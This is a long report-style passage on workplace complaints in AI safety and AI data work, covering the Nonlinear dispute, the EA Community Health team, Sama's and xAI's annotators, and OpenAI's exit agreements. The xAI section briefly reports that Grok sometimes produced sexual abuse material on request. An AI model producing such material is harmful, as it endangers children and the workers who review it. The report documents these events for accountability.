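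The pay was a stipend of $1,000 a month plus room, food, travel and other expenses, which Nonlinear valued at roughly $70,000 a year in total. Cash made up about a sixth of the package. Employees can save cash or use it to leave a job, which they can't do with benefits such as travel. Brennan examined Nonlinear's accounts and found that a quarter of what it had spent on Chloe went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, which most employers would treat as business expenses. Another third was rent. The accounts for Alice included rent on rooms she was not using, and the columns did not add up. Nonlinear points out that Chloe had agreed to these terms, and that when Alice asked for cash instead, it let her choose the amount, which she set at $72,000 a year.

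Whether Nonlinear isolated its staff depends on whether contact with other effective altruists counts as company. About seven people lived in the house on average, and the founders encouraged both employees, Alice and Chloe, to call their families. But Brennan observed that most of Nonlinear's evidence showed only that the two had plenty of contact with other effective altruists. Woods had urged Alice to spend less time with locals and more with people important to the cause, and the founders discouraged a family visit that overlapped with the arrival of leading figures in AI safety. A new employee could easily have taken such advice as an instruction.

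Woods says she asked Alice, who was in Mexico, to buy some cheap medicine from a pharmacy, including drugs for attention deficit disorder, and dropped the request when it turned out that Alice would need a prescription. Nonlinear calls this legal medicine. Brennan replied that carrying those drugs into the United States without a prescription is a felony, but thought Woods had probably not realised this. Pace's claim that Woods also asked for recreational drugs remains disputed.

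### Whether Pace's investigation was fair

Critics of Pace's post argued that it broke basic rules of journalism. Pace had collected complaints for six months and then given the accused a few days to respond. Only five people were present for many of the disputed events, and until the last week he had heard in detail from just two of them. Two hours before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, sent Pace messages contradicting one of the claims, but Pace and his colleagues decided it was too late to change the post. One of those colleagues responded to the critics that the threat of a lawsuit looked like intimidation and was a reason to publish at once.

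The critics were right that Pace should have taken the extra week. It would have been a short delay after six months of work, and it would probably have removed several errors. Pace's sources were frightened, which is a good reason to hide their names but a weaker one for refusing to look at documents. Still, none of the mistakes Brennan found undermines the account of the living arrangements and the pay, on which the two sides largely agree.

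In December 2023 Pace wrote that he was checking the two or three claims that most contradicted his post and would correct any errors. He welcomed the new documents but remained sceptical of Nonlinear's version, partly because its reply often misdescribed what he had written.

It remains unresolved whether Alice was building an independent charity. She believed she was, whereas Nonlinear says that she managed one of its own projects and tried to take control of about $240,000 that was never hers. Brennan thought the founders had given her mixed signals. The two sides also disagree about how much Alice depended on Nonlinear for money. Pace reported that she had only €700 in her account when she resigned, while Nonlinear says she had told it that her own business earned about $3,000 a month.

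For anyone thinking of reporting an employer, the most important disagreement is about retaliation. After Alice left, Woods asked her to stop attacking Nonlinear. Woods warned that she would otherwise have to defend herself by telling the truth about Alice, which, in Nonlinear's paraphrase, "will end your career". Nonlinear says that Alice was spreading damaging falsehoods, that Woods had offered several times to talk it through, and that warning someone is fairer than going public without notice. Brennan thought about the question for a long time and ended up unsure what "retaliation" means.

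Woods may have believed she was defending herself, but a former employee who receives such a message from a well-connected founder will probably stop talking, whether or not her complaints are true. Someone neutral, such as an independent board member, could have looked at both accounts in 2022. Without such a person, the argument moved to a public forum where thousands of strangers could join in.

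Nonlinear's reply also disclosed private health information about Alice, which Nonlinear argued was necessary to explain why her account was wrong. Brennan called this "completely beyond the pale" as a response to criticism, and objected that people with a mental illness can still be mistreated and are often easier to exploit. The disclosure may well do more than the lawsuit threat to discourage future complainants.

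Nonlinear says it has since stopped living with employees, made all its staff remote and dropped that form of pay, and that it now hires assistants only if they have done the job before. These sensible changes address most of the arrangements Pace complained about, although Nonlinear does not accept that it mistreated anyone.

### Earlier accounts from MIRI, CFAR and the wider movement

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor published an account on LessWrong of working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to keep very capable AI under control. Her post also covered the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked group that taught workshops on clear thinking. Taylor described secrecy so strict that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, and frequent talk of an AI catastrophe that might be only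 years away. She wrote that she had a psychotic episode in 2017 and thought these conditions had contributed to it.

The replies ran to hundreds of comments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that Taylor had left out the influence of a social circle outside both organisations, and Taylor disputed the weight he gave it. Several people who had worked at CFAR rejected an anonymous commenter's harsher claims about it. Nobody can work out from a forum thread what caused one person's illness, but Taylor's account is better evidence about the secrecy, because she experienced it directly.

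In February 2023 TIME magazine reported that seven women had described sexual misconduct in EA circles, ranging from harassment and coercion to assault. Some of the more than 30 people TIME interviewed thought that the overlap between professional and private life made it harder to turn down an advance or complain about one, since the man might also influence jobs or grants. The article covered a whole movement with thousands of members, so it cannot show whether harassment is more common there than in, for example, academia, or how much of it took place between colleagues at AI safety organisations.

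Later that month a trustee of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity, identified himself as the man in one of the accounts, apologised and resigned. Julia Wise had known about the incident since 2021 and acknowledged mistakes in how she had handled it. The charity then hired outside investigators. The case raised the question of whether Wise's team, whose job was to receive complaints about people throughout the movement, could properly handle complaints about the trustees of its own parent charity.

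### How the Community Health team handles complaints

Wise's team, Community Health, is the movement's main place to take a complaint outside one's own employer. It is not an HR department, although according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* it has given some small organisations similar help. The team also advises employers. In one of its examples, a fictionalised version of a real case, an AI safety fellowship learned of serious misconduct by one fellow towards another and asked the team what to do and what to tell the other fellows.

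A worker can report through a web form, anonymously or by name. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* advises anonymous reporters to leave a throwaway email address, because the team may be able to do little without asking them questions. A caseworker first discusses how confidential the report should be, then listens, and may ask permission to hear from the other people involved. The reporter can also ask the team to keep a particular staff member out of the case. *Contact people for the EA community*, a 2024 forum post, gives the example of a staff member who is friends with someone involved.

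The team cannot order an employer to pay wages or hand over documents. According to Wise, it can talk to the accused person about their behaviour, bar them from CEA's events, tell other groups about the problem or, very rarely, warn the public. It may also do nothing. Her anonymised summaries of about a year of cases, mostly from 2021, include two in which the team barred someone from conferences and three in which it advised grantmakers. Most of the others ended in conversations, advice or no action.

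One of the grantmaker cases shows what such a team can do well. A funder had heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the report to its source, found the problem was more minor than the rumour suggested, and with permission told the funder what had happened. Someone might have lost a grant if nobody had checked the rumour. The person who had raised the concern afterwards discussed it with the person it was about, with Wise on the call.

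Checking a report is much harder when the person who made it does not want the accused to know. Wise described a composite case of a man she called Steve. Several people had told her that he was pushy or intimidating, but none would let her identify them to him. When Steve applied to attend a conference, she turned him down and could not tell him why. She accepted that this is unfair if the accusations are wrong, and said that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her view of a case a great deal. But she would not break confidentiality, because she thought people would then stop coming to her.

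Nonlinear says it was treated with this kind of caution for a year and a half, when people shunned it and disinvited it from events because of stories it considered false. It says it kept quiet about its own side during that time. Pace, who was on the opposite side of the dispute, also disliked the secrecy, because people often don't know what they are accused of or why they are being punished. He also found that four of his interviewees would help him only if he did not share their information with the Community Health team. Some of them feared that sharing it could hurt their chances of funding.

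Chana Messinger, a manager on the team, replied to Pace that the team's role was not always clear and apologised for the difficulties this caused. Someone who mistakenly believes that the team investigates and punishes wrongdoing may report to it and wait, instead of going to a lawyer or an employment agency that could act.

The team's conflicts of interest come partly from its place within CEA and Effective Ventures. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) says that CEA was then a project of Effective Ventures, and that the team might have to share reports of serious misconduct with that charity's lawyers. If the accused worked or volunteered for the charity, the charity could take disciplinary action even if the reporter did not want any. The charity would try to hide the reporter's identity but could not always do so. *Resources for group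 organizers on supporting a good culture* similarly warns that complaints against CEA's own staff go to the legal team and perhaps to CEA's personnel department.

An employer has good reason for such a rule, since it may have a legal duty to act once it knows about harassment. But those lawyers work for the organisation, and someone who wanted a confidential chat could find that they have started a formal process. To avoid this, the team suggests that a worried person first email an assistant a few names, including some decoys, and ask which of those people work for the charity. The suggestion is thoughtful, but few people in distress are likely to read a long policy closely enough to find it.

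The team's influence over careers creates a second conflict. The people who hear complaints also advise on grants and on who should attend conferences, where many people in the field find jobs. This gives them some power to protect others from a harmful person without a public fight. But complainants who annoy the team, or whom the team does not believe, may worry about their next grant. That worry can persist even if caseworkers are fair, because nobody outside the team can see how they use what they know. An independent body with no say over grants or events would remove much of the problem, but it would also lack most of the team's power to act.

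### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, has most of what Nonlinear lacked, including a chief executive, a chair, founding universities and government funding for much of its work. Its research goes well beyond AI safety, but it is a useful comparison because its staff complained collectively and in public.

In 2024 around 180 staff at the Alan Turing Institute signed a letter saying that they had no confidence in the leadership or its commitment to diversity, after the institute had appointed four men to senior roles. *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025) reports that in August 2025 whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They raised eight concerns, including that the government could withdraw £100 million of funding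 and that the institute might then collapse.

A letter with 180 names gives its signatories protection that a complaint from a team of five cannot, because managers can hardly dismiss all of them and no single signatory stands out. The institute's staff could also bypass the leadership and complain to a regulator. Nonlinear's two employees could have done the same, but they would have been on their own, and the founders would have known at once who had complained.

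While staff were complaining about the culture, Peter Kyle, the science secretary, was pressing the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and suggesting its leadership might have to change. Around 50 employees had recently learned they were at risk of redundancy as projects on online safety, housing and health inequality closed. Some of the anger was therefore about jobs and the institute's purpose. Staff who feared redundancy could still be right about a toxic culture, but it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed to the complaint.

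The institute's public reply was mainly about its direction. A spokesperson told the Guardian that it was focusing on "real-world impact", including more work on defence and national security. Jean Innes, the chief executive, and Doug Gurr, the chair, told staff that a working group of officials and employees had met to discuss the changes. An adviser quoted by Faragher said many people had stayed because they believed in the institute as an open place doing valuable public work, but now wondered where their jobs would be.

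Innes announced in September 2025, within weeks of the complaint, that she would step down. The government had been pushing for new leadership before the complaint, so the whistleblowers may have had little to do with her departure. Her departure also does not show whether any of their eight concerns was justified.

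## Contract workers who label data and test models

Contract workers grade a model's answers, often by marking the better of two. They also label images, audio and text so that a model learns to recognise what they contain, including violence and abuse. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by persuading it to explain how to hurt someone, so that the lab can fix the weakness before the public finds it. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), a paper on how the designers of such tasks warn workers about them, a growing share of the work left to people is disturbing as software takes over the routine labelling.

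### How a complaint travels from worker to lab

The brokers and outsourcing companies that sell this work to labs, known as vendors, also set the workers' deadlines. One vendor may serve several rival labs. Scale AI had Google, Meta and OpenAI as customers until June 2025, when Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to leave, amid concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' models. Labellers can lose work because of such a deal even if their labelling was good.

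In February 2026 workers at Sama, an American outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers what they had seen while labelling video from Meta's smart glasses. Some clips showed people using the toilet or having sex, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta in row after workers who say they saw smart glasses users*, which carries a BBC report. In one, a man had apparently left his glasses recording in a bedroom where a woman then undressed. The workers were unhappy about having to watch the clips and worried about the people in them.

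The workers had little reason to tell a manager. One worker quoted in NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company Whose Workers Revealed Ray-Ban AI Glasses Recorded Users* said, "If you start asking questions, you are gone." Their employer, Sama, could not have solved the problem anyway, because Meta designed the glasses and controlled which recordings went to reviewers. Any complaint would have gone first to Sama, which had good reason not to annoy Meta because it depended on Meta's contract.

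Meta said users had clearly consented to people reviewing this content. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*, it also said it filters the material, for example by blurring faces. Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the claims, and ended the contract in April. Sama made 1,108 people redundant. They were given six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

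Meta said it dropped Sama because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta left because staff had spoken out, and Meta did not address the allegation. The timing fits the workers' version, but a client might also drop a contractor because its staff had described private footage to reporters. Either way, other annotators have now seen a thousand people lose their jobs soon after a few of them talked to a newspaper. The newspaper coverage led Britain's data regulator to write to Meta and Kenya's to open an investigation, which a complaint to Sama probably would not have done.

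### OpenAI's rule for its extended workforce

Under OpenAI's policy of January 2026, members of its "extended workforce" are to report misconduct to their own employer first, except in an emergency or when OpenAI employees are involved. OpenAI expects the employer to pass the report on "as appropriate", for example if the conduct happened at OpenAI's offices or threatened its business or employees. Unpaid hours at a vendor, or a labeller's distress at home, would fit neither example. The vendor therefore decides whether to pass such a complaint on to OpenAI, even when the complaint is about the vendor itself.

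The rule makes some sense because the vendor runs the payroll and can discipline a supervisor, which OpenAI usually can't. The word "first" also implies that a worker can go to OpenAI later if the employer does nothing, and the policy lists "your OpenAI contact" and the anonymous Integrity Line among its channels for reporting misconduct. But a freelancer who gets tasks through a website may have no contact at OpenAI and may not know which lab the tasks are for.

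The requirement to go to the vendor first is in a footnote to the passage on misconduct, and the policy sets no such condition for AI safety concerns. An annotator who found that a model wrote abuse material on request could report it directly to OpenAI's compliance team, but would normally have to go to the vendor first with a complaint about the hours spent reading that material.

OpenAI has relied on a vendor's assurances before. In January 2023 TIME reported that Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI, including descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse any task without penalty. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare because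 of pressure to be productive. Sama disputed parts of their account, including how much text they had to read.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Kenyan courts have been considering since 2022 whether a technology company is responsible for its contractor's workers. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued over poor conditions and irregular pay, and alleged that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. In 2023 about 185 other moderators sued, saying that Sama had sacked them and that Majorel, the next contractor, had refused to consider hiring them. They are seeking $1.6 billion, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The moderators removed posts rather than training AI, but their work involved much the same material and the same chain of companies.

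Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. The moderators say they watched videos of killings and child abuse for hours without enough access to counsellors.

In June 2023 the employment court found, in an interim decision, that Meta was the "principal" employer, partly because the moderators used its technology and worked to its performance targets. The court also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, according to DW's *Kenya*. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. But it did not uphold an order that had suspended the moderators' sackings and kept them on pay, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

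These rulings settle where the moderators can sue, but not whether their allegations are true. Some coverage doesn't make this distinction clear. allAfrica's *Kenya* reported in April 2026 that the court had ruled in the moderators' favour, but the only order it described required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have brought a separate claim for 3.6 billion shillings.

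In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, and cited the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Moderators who win against Sama may be able to collect little, so it now matters much more whether Meta is liable. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, argues that outsourcing leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor while another company benefits from their labour. It wants compensation and tighter regulation of the industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

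Low pay is a problem in the United States as well as in poorer countries. The Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or less than $23,000 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union's survey probably reaches more unhappy workers than contented ones. Still, people on that income can't easily give up a week's work to pursue a complaint.

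### How much psychological harm the work does

The best recent measurements concern content moderators, whose work resembles the harsher kinds of labelling. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two thirds had handled child abuse content. The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technology support workers who did not expect to see such material. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in the Seattle group for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

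| Group | People | Probable PTSD by questionnaire | PTSD by clinical interview | Probable depression by questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International moderators | 166 | 25.9% | No interviews | 48.5% |
| Seattle moderators | 19 | 26.3% | 1 person | 42.1% |
| Seattle labellers and support staff | 26 | 15.4% | Nobody | 30.8% |

The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8 per cent for the international group, based only on the 90 people who reported a serious trauma. The trauma may not have come from work, since the questionnaire covers a person's whole life.

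Five Seattle moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one. If the questionnaire overstated PTSD as much abroad, the true rate there would be far below a quarter, though nobody has checked. In the interviews, the moderators still had more severe PTSD symptoms than workers in the comparison job, although their average score was only about 5 out of 80. They were also roughly eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but with groups this small, a few different volunteers could change that ratio a great deal.

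Doctors found much worse symptoms among the Kenyan moderators. CNN reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had assessed 144 of them for the lawsuit and classed 81 per cent as having severe PTSD. These moderators had joined a lawsuit about trauma, so they are not typical of moderators in general. They may also have had a much harder job than the Seattle group, most of whom earned at least $90,000 a year.

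Red-teaming could harm workers in a different way, because the tester helps to create the disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how testers role-play with the model until it produces something harmful, write down how bad it was, and start again. Someone who has spent a day pretending to be an abuser may feel guilt as well as disgust. Many red-teamers are not formal employees and may lack benefits that would pay for therapy. Nobody seems to have measured how often red-teamers become ill, and rates among moderators are only a rough guide.

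### What xAI's annotators described

Annotators can face the same problems when they work for the lab directly. In spring 2025 xAI asked employees on its human data team, which trains Grok, to sign a waiver. The waiver warned that they would encounter violent and sexual content that might be "disturbing, traumatising" or stressful, according to a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The company had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two people said this had changed by that summer.

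Business Insider published further accounts in September 2025. It interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, and 12 of them described explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Workers said Grok had, on rare occasions, produced such material. AIWI's casebook overstates the claim about abuse material by attributing it to all the workers interviewed.

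Some annotators transcribed users' sexual conversations with Grok, which one of them called "audio porn". Several felt they were eavesdropping on people who didn't know anyone was listening. Tangermann recounts in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that one former worker told Business Insider they had quit over the amount of upsetting material, and that another said "It actually made me sick".

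xAI did have a procedure. It told workers to flag illegal content in an internal system, which kept it out of future training data, and more recently to tell a manager too, Storyboard18 reported. That protects the model better than the person who has just seen the image. Reporting between teams was also poor. Safety staff at X, the social network that carries Grok, struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

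xAI issued no official response to the September accounts, according to Storyboard18, and neither the company nor Musk answered the Washington Post's detailed questions. Musk has called removing child exploitation material his "priority #1". In January 2026, after Grok had produced a wave of sexualised images, he said that he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that the company fixed such failures immediately. America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said that xAI had filed no reports with it for 2024. That figure cannot show what the company did with material its workers flagged in 2025.

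Shortly before the accounts were published, xAI laid off at least 500 annotators, telling them by email on a Friday night, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). Asked about the cuts, xAI pointed to its plans to hire specialists. The layoffs show how little job security annotators had even when they worked for xAI directly rather than through a vendor.

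### Exposure limits, counselling and the right to refuse

The evidence that capping hours spent on disturbing material protects workers is mixed. Earlier surveys by Spence and colleagues found more distress among moderators with more exposure. Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours did not predict how severe the symptoms of PTSD or depression were, but their analysis adjusted for how upsetting people found their intrusive memories of the work. If longer exposure makes people ill by giving them more upsetting memories, this adjustment would hide much of its effect, so the finding is a poor reason to abandon limits.

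Changing how the material looks may also help. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan of Google tested this on working reviewers in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019). Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced their emotional effect, while full blurring made the job difficult. The study measured mood, so it does not show that greyscale prevents illness, but the change costs almost nothing.

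The effect of counselling is harder to judge. Gauthier and colleagues found less depression among workers who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously, but their measure combined access to counselling with general attitudes. Depression may also lead workers to rate their workplace more negatively. Even unlimited counselling does little for workers who miss a target if they attend a session.

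Moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. This may be because people who feel ill withdraw, but secrecy could also make recovery harder. Labs and vendors could at least state in their confidentiality agreements that workers may discuss what they have seen with a therapist, partner or colleague.

A right to refuse material lets workers protect themselves before they become ill, provided that they don't lose money or future tasks by refusing. A waiver like xAI's includes a warning but doesn't give workers this right. For workers paid by the task, the right would need to include pay for the time spent opening and declining a file, and other work to do instead.

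## Contracts and equity terms that restrict what workers can say

Researchers at frontier labs sign agreements that limit what they can say, usually when they join and sometimes again when they leave. Some of the terms protect real secrets, but others let a company punish criticism that reveals no secrets.

### What each kind of term forbids

A non-disclosure agreement usually still applies after a worker leaves, and breaking it can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports on dismissals in autumn 2026. Non-disclosure agreements are often vaguely worded, and someone who can't tell whether a worry about testing is confidential may decide to say nothing about the company at all.

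A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than a confidentiality agreement does, because it also covers opinions and public facts. Companies commonly offer severance pay in exchange for signing one. Under a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the departing employee, which can suit both sides after a bitter dispute.

A non-compete agreement stops people from working for a rival for a set time after they leave. Workers who would have to wait a year before joining a rival have more reason to avoid a quarrel with their employer, even though the agreement doesn't directly restrict what they say. California voids nearly all non-competes, while British courts enforce one if it goes no further than is needed to protect the employer's legitimate interests. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the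 rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

Under a forced arbitration clause, workers agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They can still win, but the hearing and the evidence usually stay private, so colleagues with the same complaint may never learn of it. American courts enforce most of these clauses, and in 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from requiring them. British workers can take most employment claims to a public tribunal whatever they signed beforehand.

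The last source of pressure is equity. Vested equity means shares or share-like rights that a worker has already earned. Staff at a listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, can sell theirs on the stock market. Staff at a private lab mostly have to wait for a tender offer, which is a sale that the company arranges. The company may decide who takes part. Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* (2026) that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

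In *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, said he could not sell about $700,000 in shares until OpenAI went public and a further waiting period passed. He still publicly called the labs overvalued. He was criticising their price rather than their safety, and nobody had threatened his shares, but he said the shares were a huge part of his wealth and that he was "stressing" about them.

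### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI received what looked like a routine release of legal claims. The document also banned them from ever criticising the company and prohibited them from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Under the termination letter, departing employees had 60 days to sign or lose their vested units. These were rights to a capped share of OpenAI's profits, which the company then used in place of ordinary shares. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

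When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. Units are worth little while their owner is barred from selling them, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Its incorporation documents also allowed it to cut any dismissed employee's holdings to zero and gave it complete discretion over who could sell.

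The secrecy clause made all of this harder to resist. Departing employees had to decide without knowing what others before them had done, and outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because a contract required it. Some people in AI safety have since published statements that they are not bound by any secret agreement. They would take these statements down if they signed one.

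Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman apologised on X, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents, dated April 2023.

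Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the clause, but chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had first-hand experience of the company, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration was part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on his underlying allegations.

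On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless the terms were mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees. AIWI cites a forum post estimating that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Most of the others had no particular reason to announce it, so the low number is poor evidence that OpenAI had not released them.

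The letter did not cover tender offers. In June 2024, CNBC reported that the company would let current and former staff sell shares on the same terms, which closed most of that gap.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

The terms became public largely because Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, refused to sign. According to TIME, the equity he stood to lose was worth about $2 million, and AIWI says it made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

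The percentage comes from Kokotajlo, who wrote at the time that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of the total. He later confirmed to a reader that the total included the equity. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $350,000 left. The $2 million is less certain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used it in a question in an April 2025 interview, and Kokotajlo neither confirmed nor corrected it.

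When he refused, he believed he was giving up the money, but he seems to have kept the equity. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's units, and in the interview he described another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, as the one who had "actually lost it".

Kokotajlo told Patel that several friends had signed on their last day without reading everything. The warning about equity was at the top, and the ban on criticism came a couple of pages later. He was also tempted to sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, on the assumption that it would never dare to sue. Even after taking legal advice, he was afraid of breaking the law by accident, though he later thought he had been more afraid than he needed to be. His pay from two years at OpenAI made the decision easier, since losing the equity would hardly have changed how his family lived.

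As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner's case was closer to normal business practice. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity, so the company offered to let some vest if he signed, and he declined. OpenAI was offering him something extra for his silence, whereas Kokotajlo stood to lose pay he had already earned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who were still at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign openly, and he said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers.

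The signatories made four requests of AI companies:

1. Companies should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and should not punish such criticism by blocking vested benefits.
2. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They should let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
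4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met part of the first request by dropping its exit terms. In response to the letter, it agreed that rigorous debate about the technology was crucial and said it had an anonymous hotline. A hotline run by the company does not meet the second request, which also asks for a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

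The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would in effect decide when the other processes had failed. That employee might be wrong, and nobody can take back a published secret. But if workers could never go public, a company could suppress a serious warning by running a bad internal process. As a compromise, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, workers should use it first.

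### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices how companies treat investors. Its Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from hindering a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the ban covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. People whose information leads to a large enough penalty can receive 10 to 30 per cent of it.

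In July 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements broke this rule, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, Whistleblower Network News reported. The Washington Post, which obtained their letter, reported that they also alleged staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, called the contracts illegal in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), but that is an advocate's view and not a finding. OpenAI replied that its policy protected workers' rights to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement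 terms.

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 and asked for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Altman wrote publicly that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public.

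The SEC can penalise a company over a restrictive clause without showing that the company ever enforced it. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over exit agreements that about 148 people had signed, according to *SEC Enforcement* (Ervine, 2026). The agreements expressly let former employees take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any reward. Foot Locker admitted nothing, and the SEC had no sign that the clause had stopped anyone. Privately held companies can face penalties too. Monolith Resources, an energy business, paid $225,000 in 2023.

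Foot Locker's penalty works out at about $1,000 per agreement. J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty in January 2024, over agreements with clients, was the largest under the rule at the time, according to the National Law Review. Even that would be small for a lab worth tens of billions of dollars. An employee can rely on the rule if they believe that a lab misled investors about its safety testing, but probably not if they simply believe that a model is dangerous.

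### Employers' case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep some things confidential. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Disclosing a safety finding can also be dangerous, for example if it is a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon.

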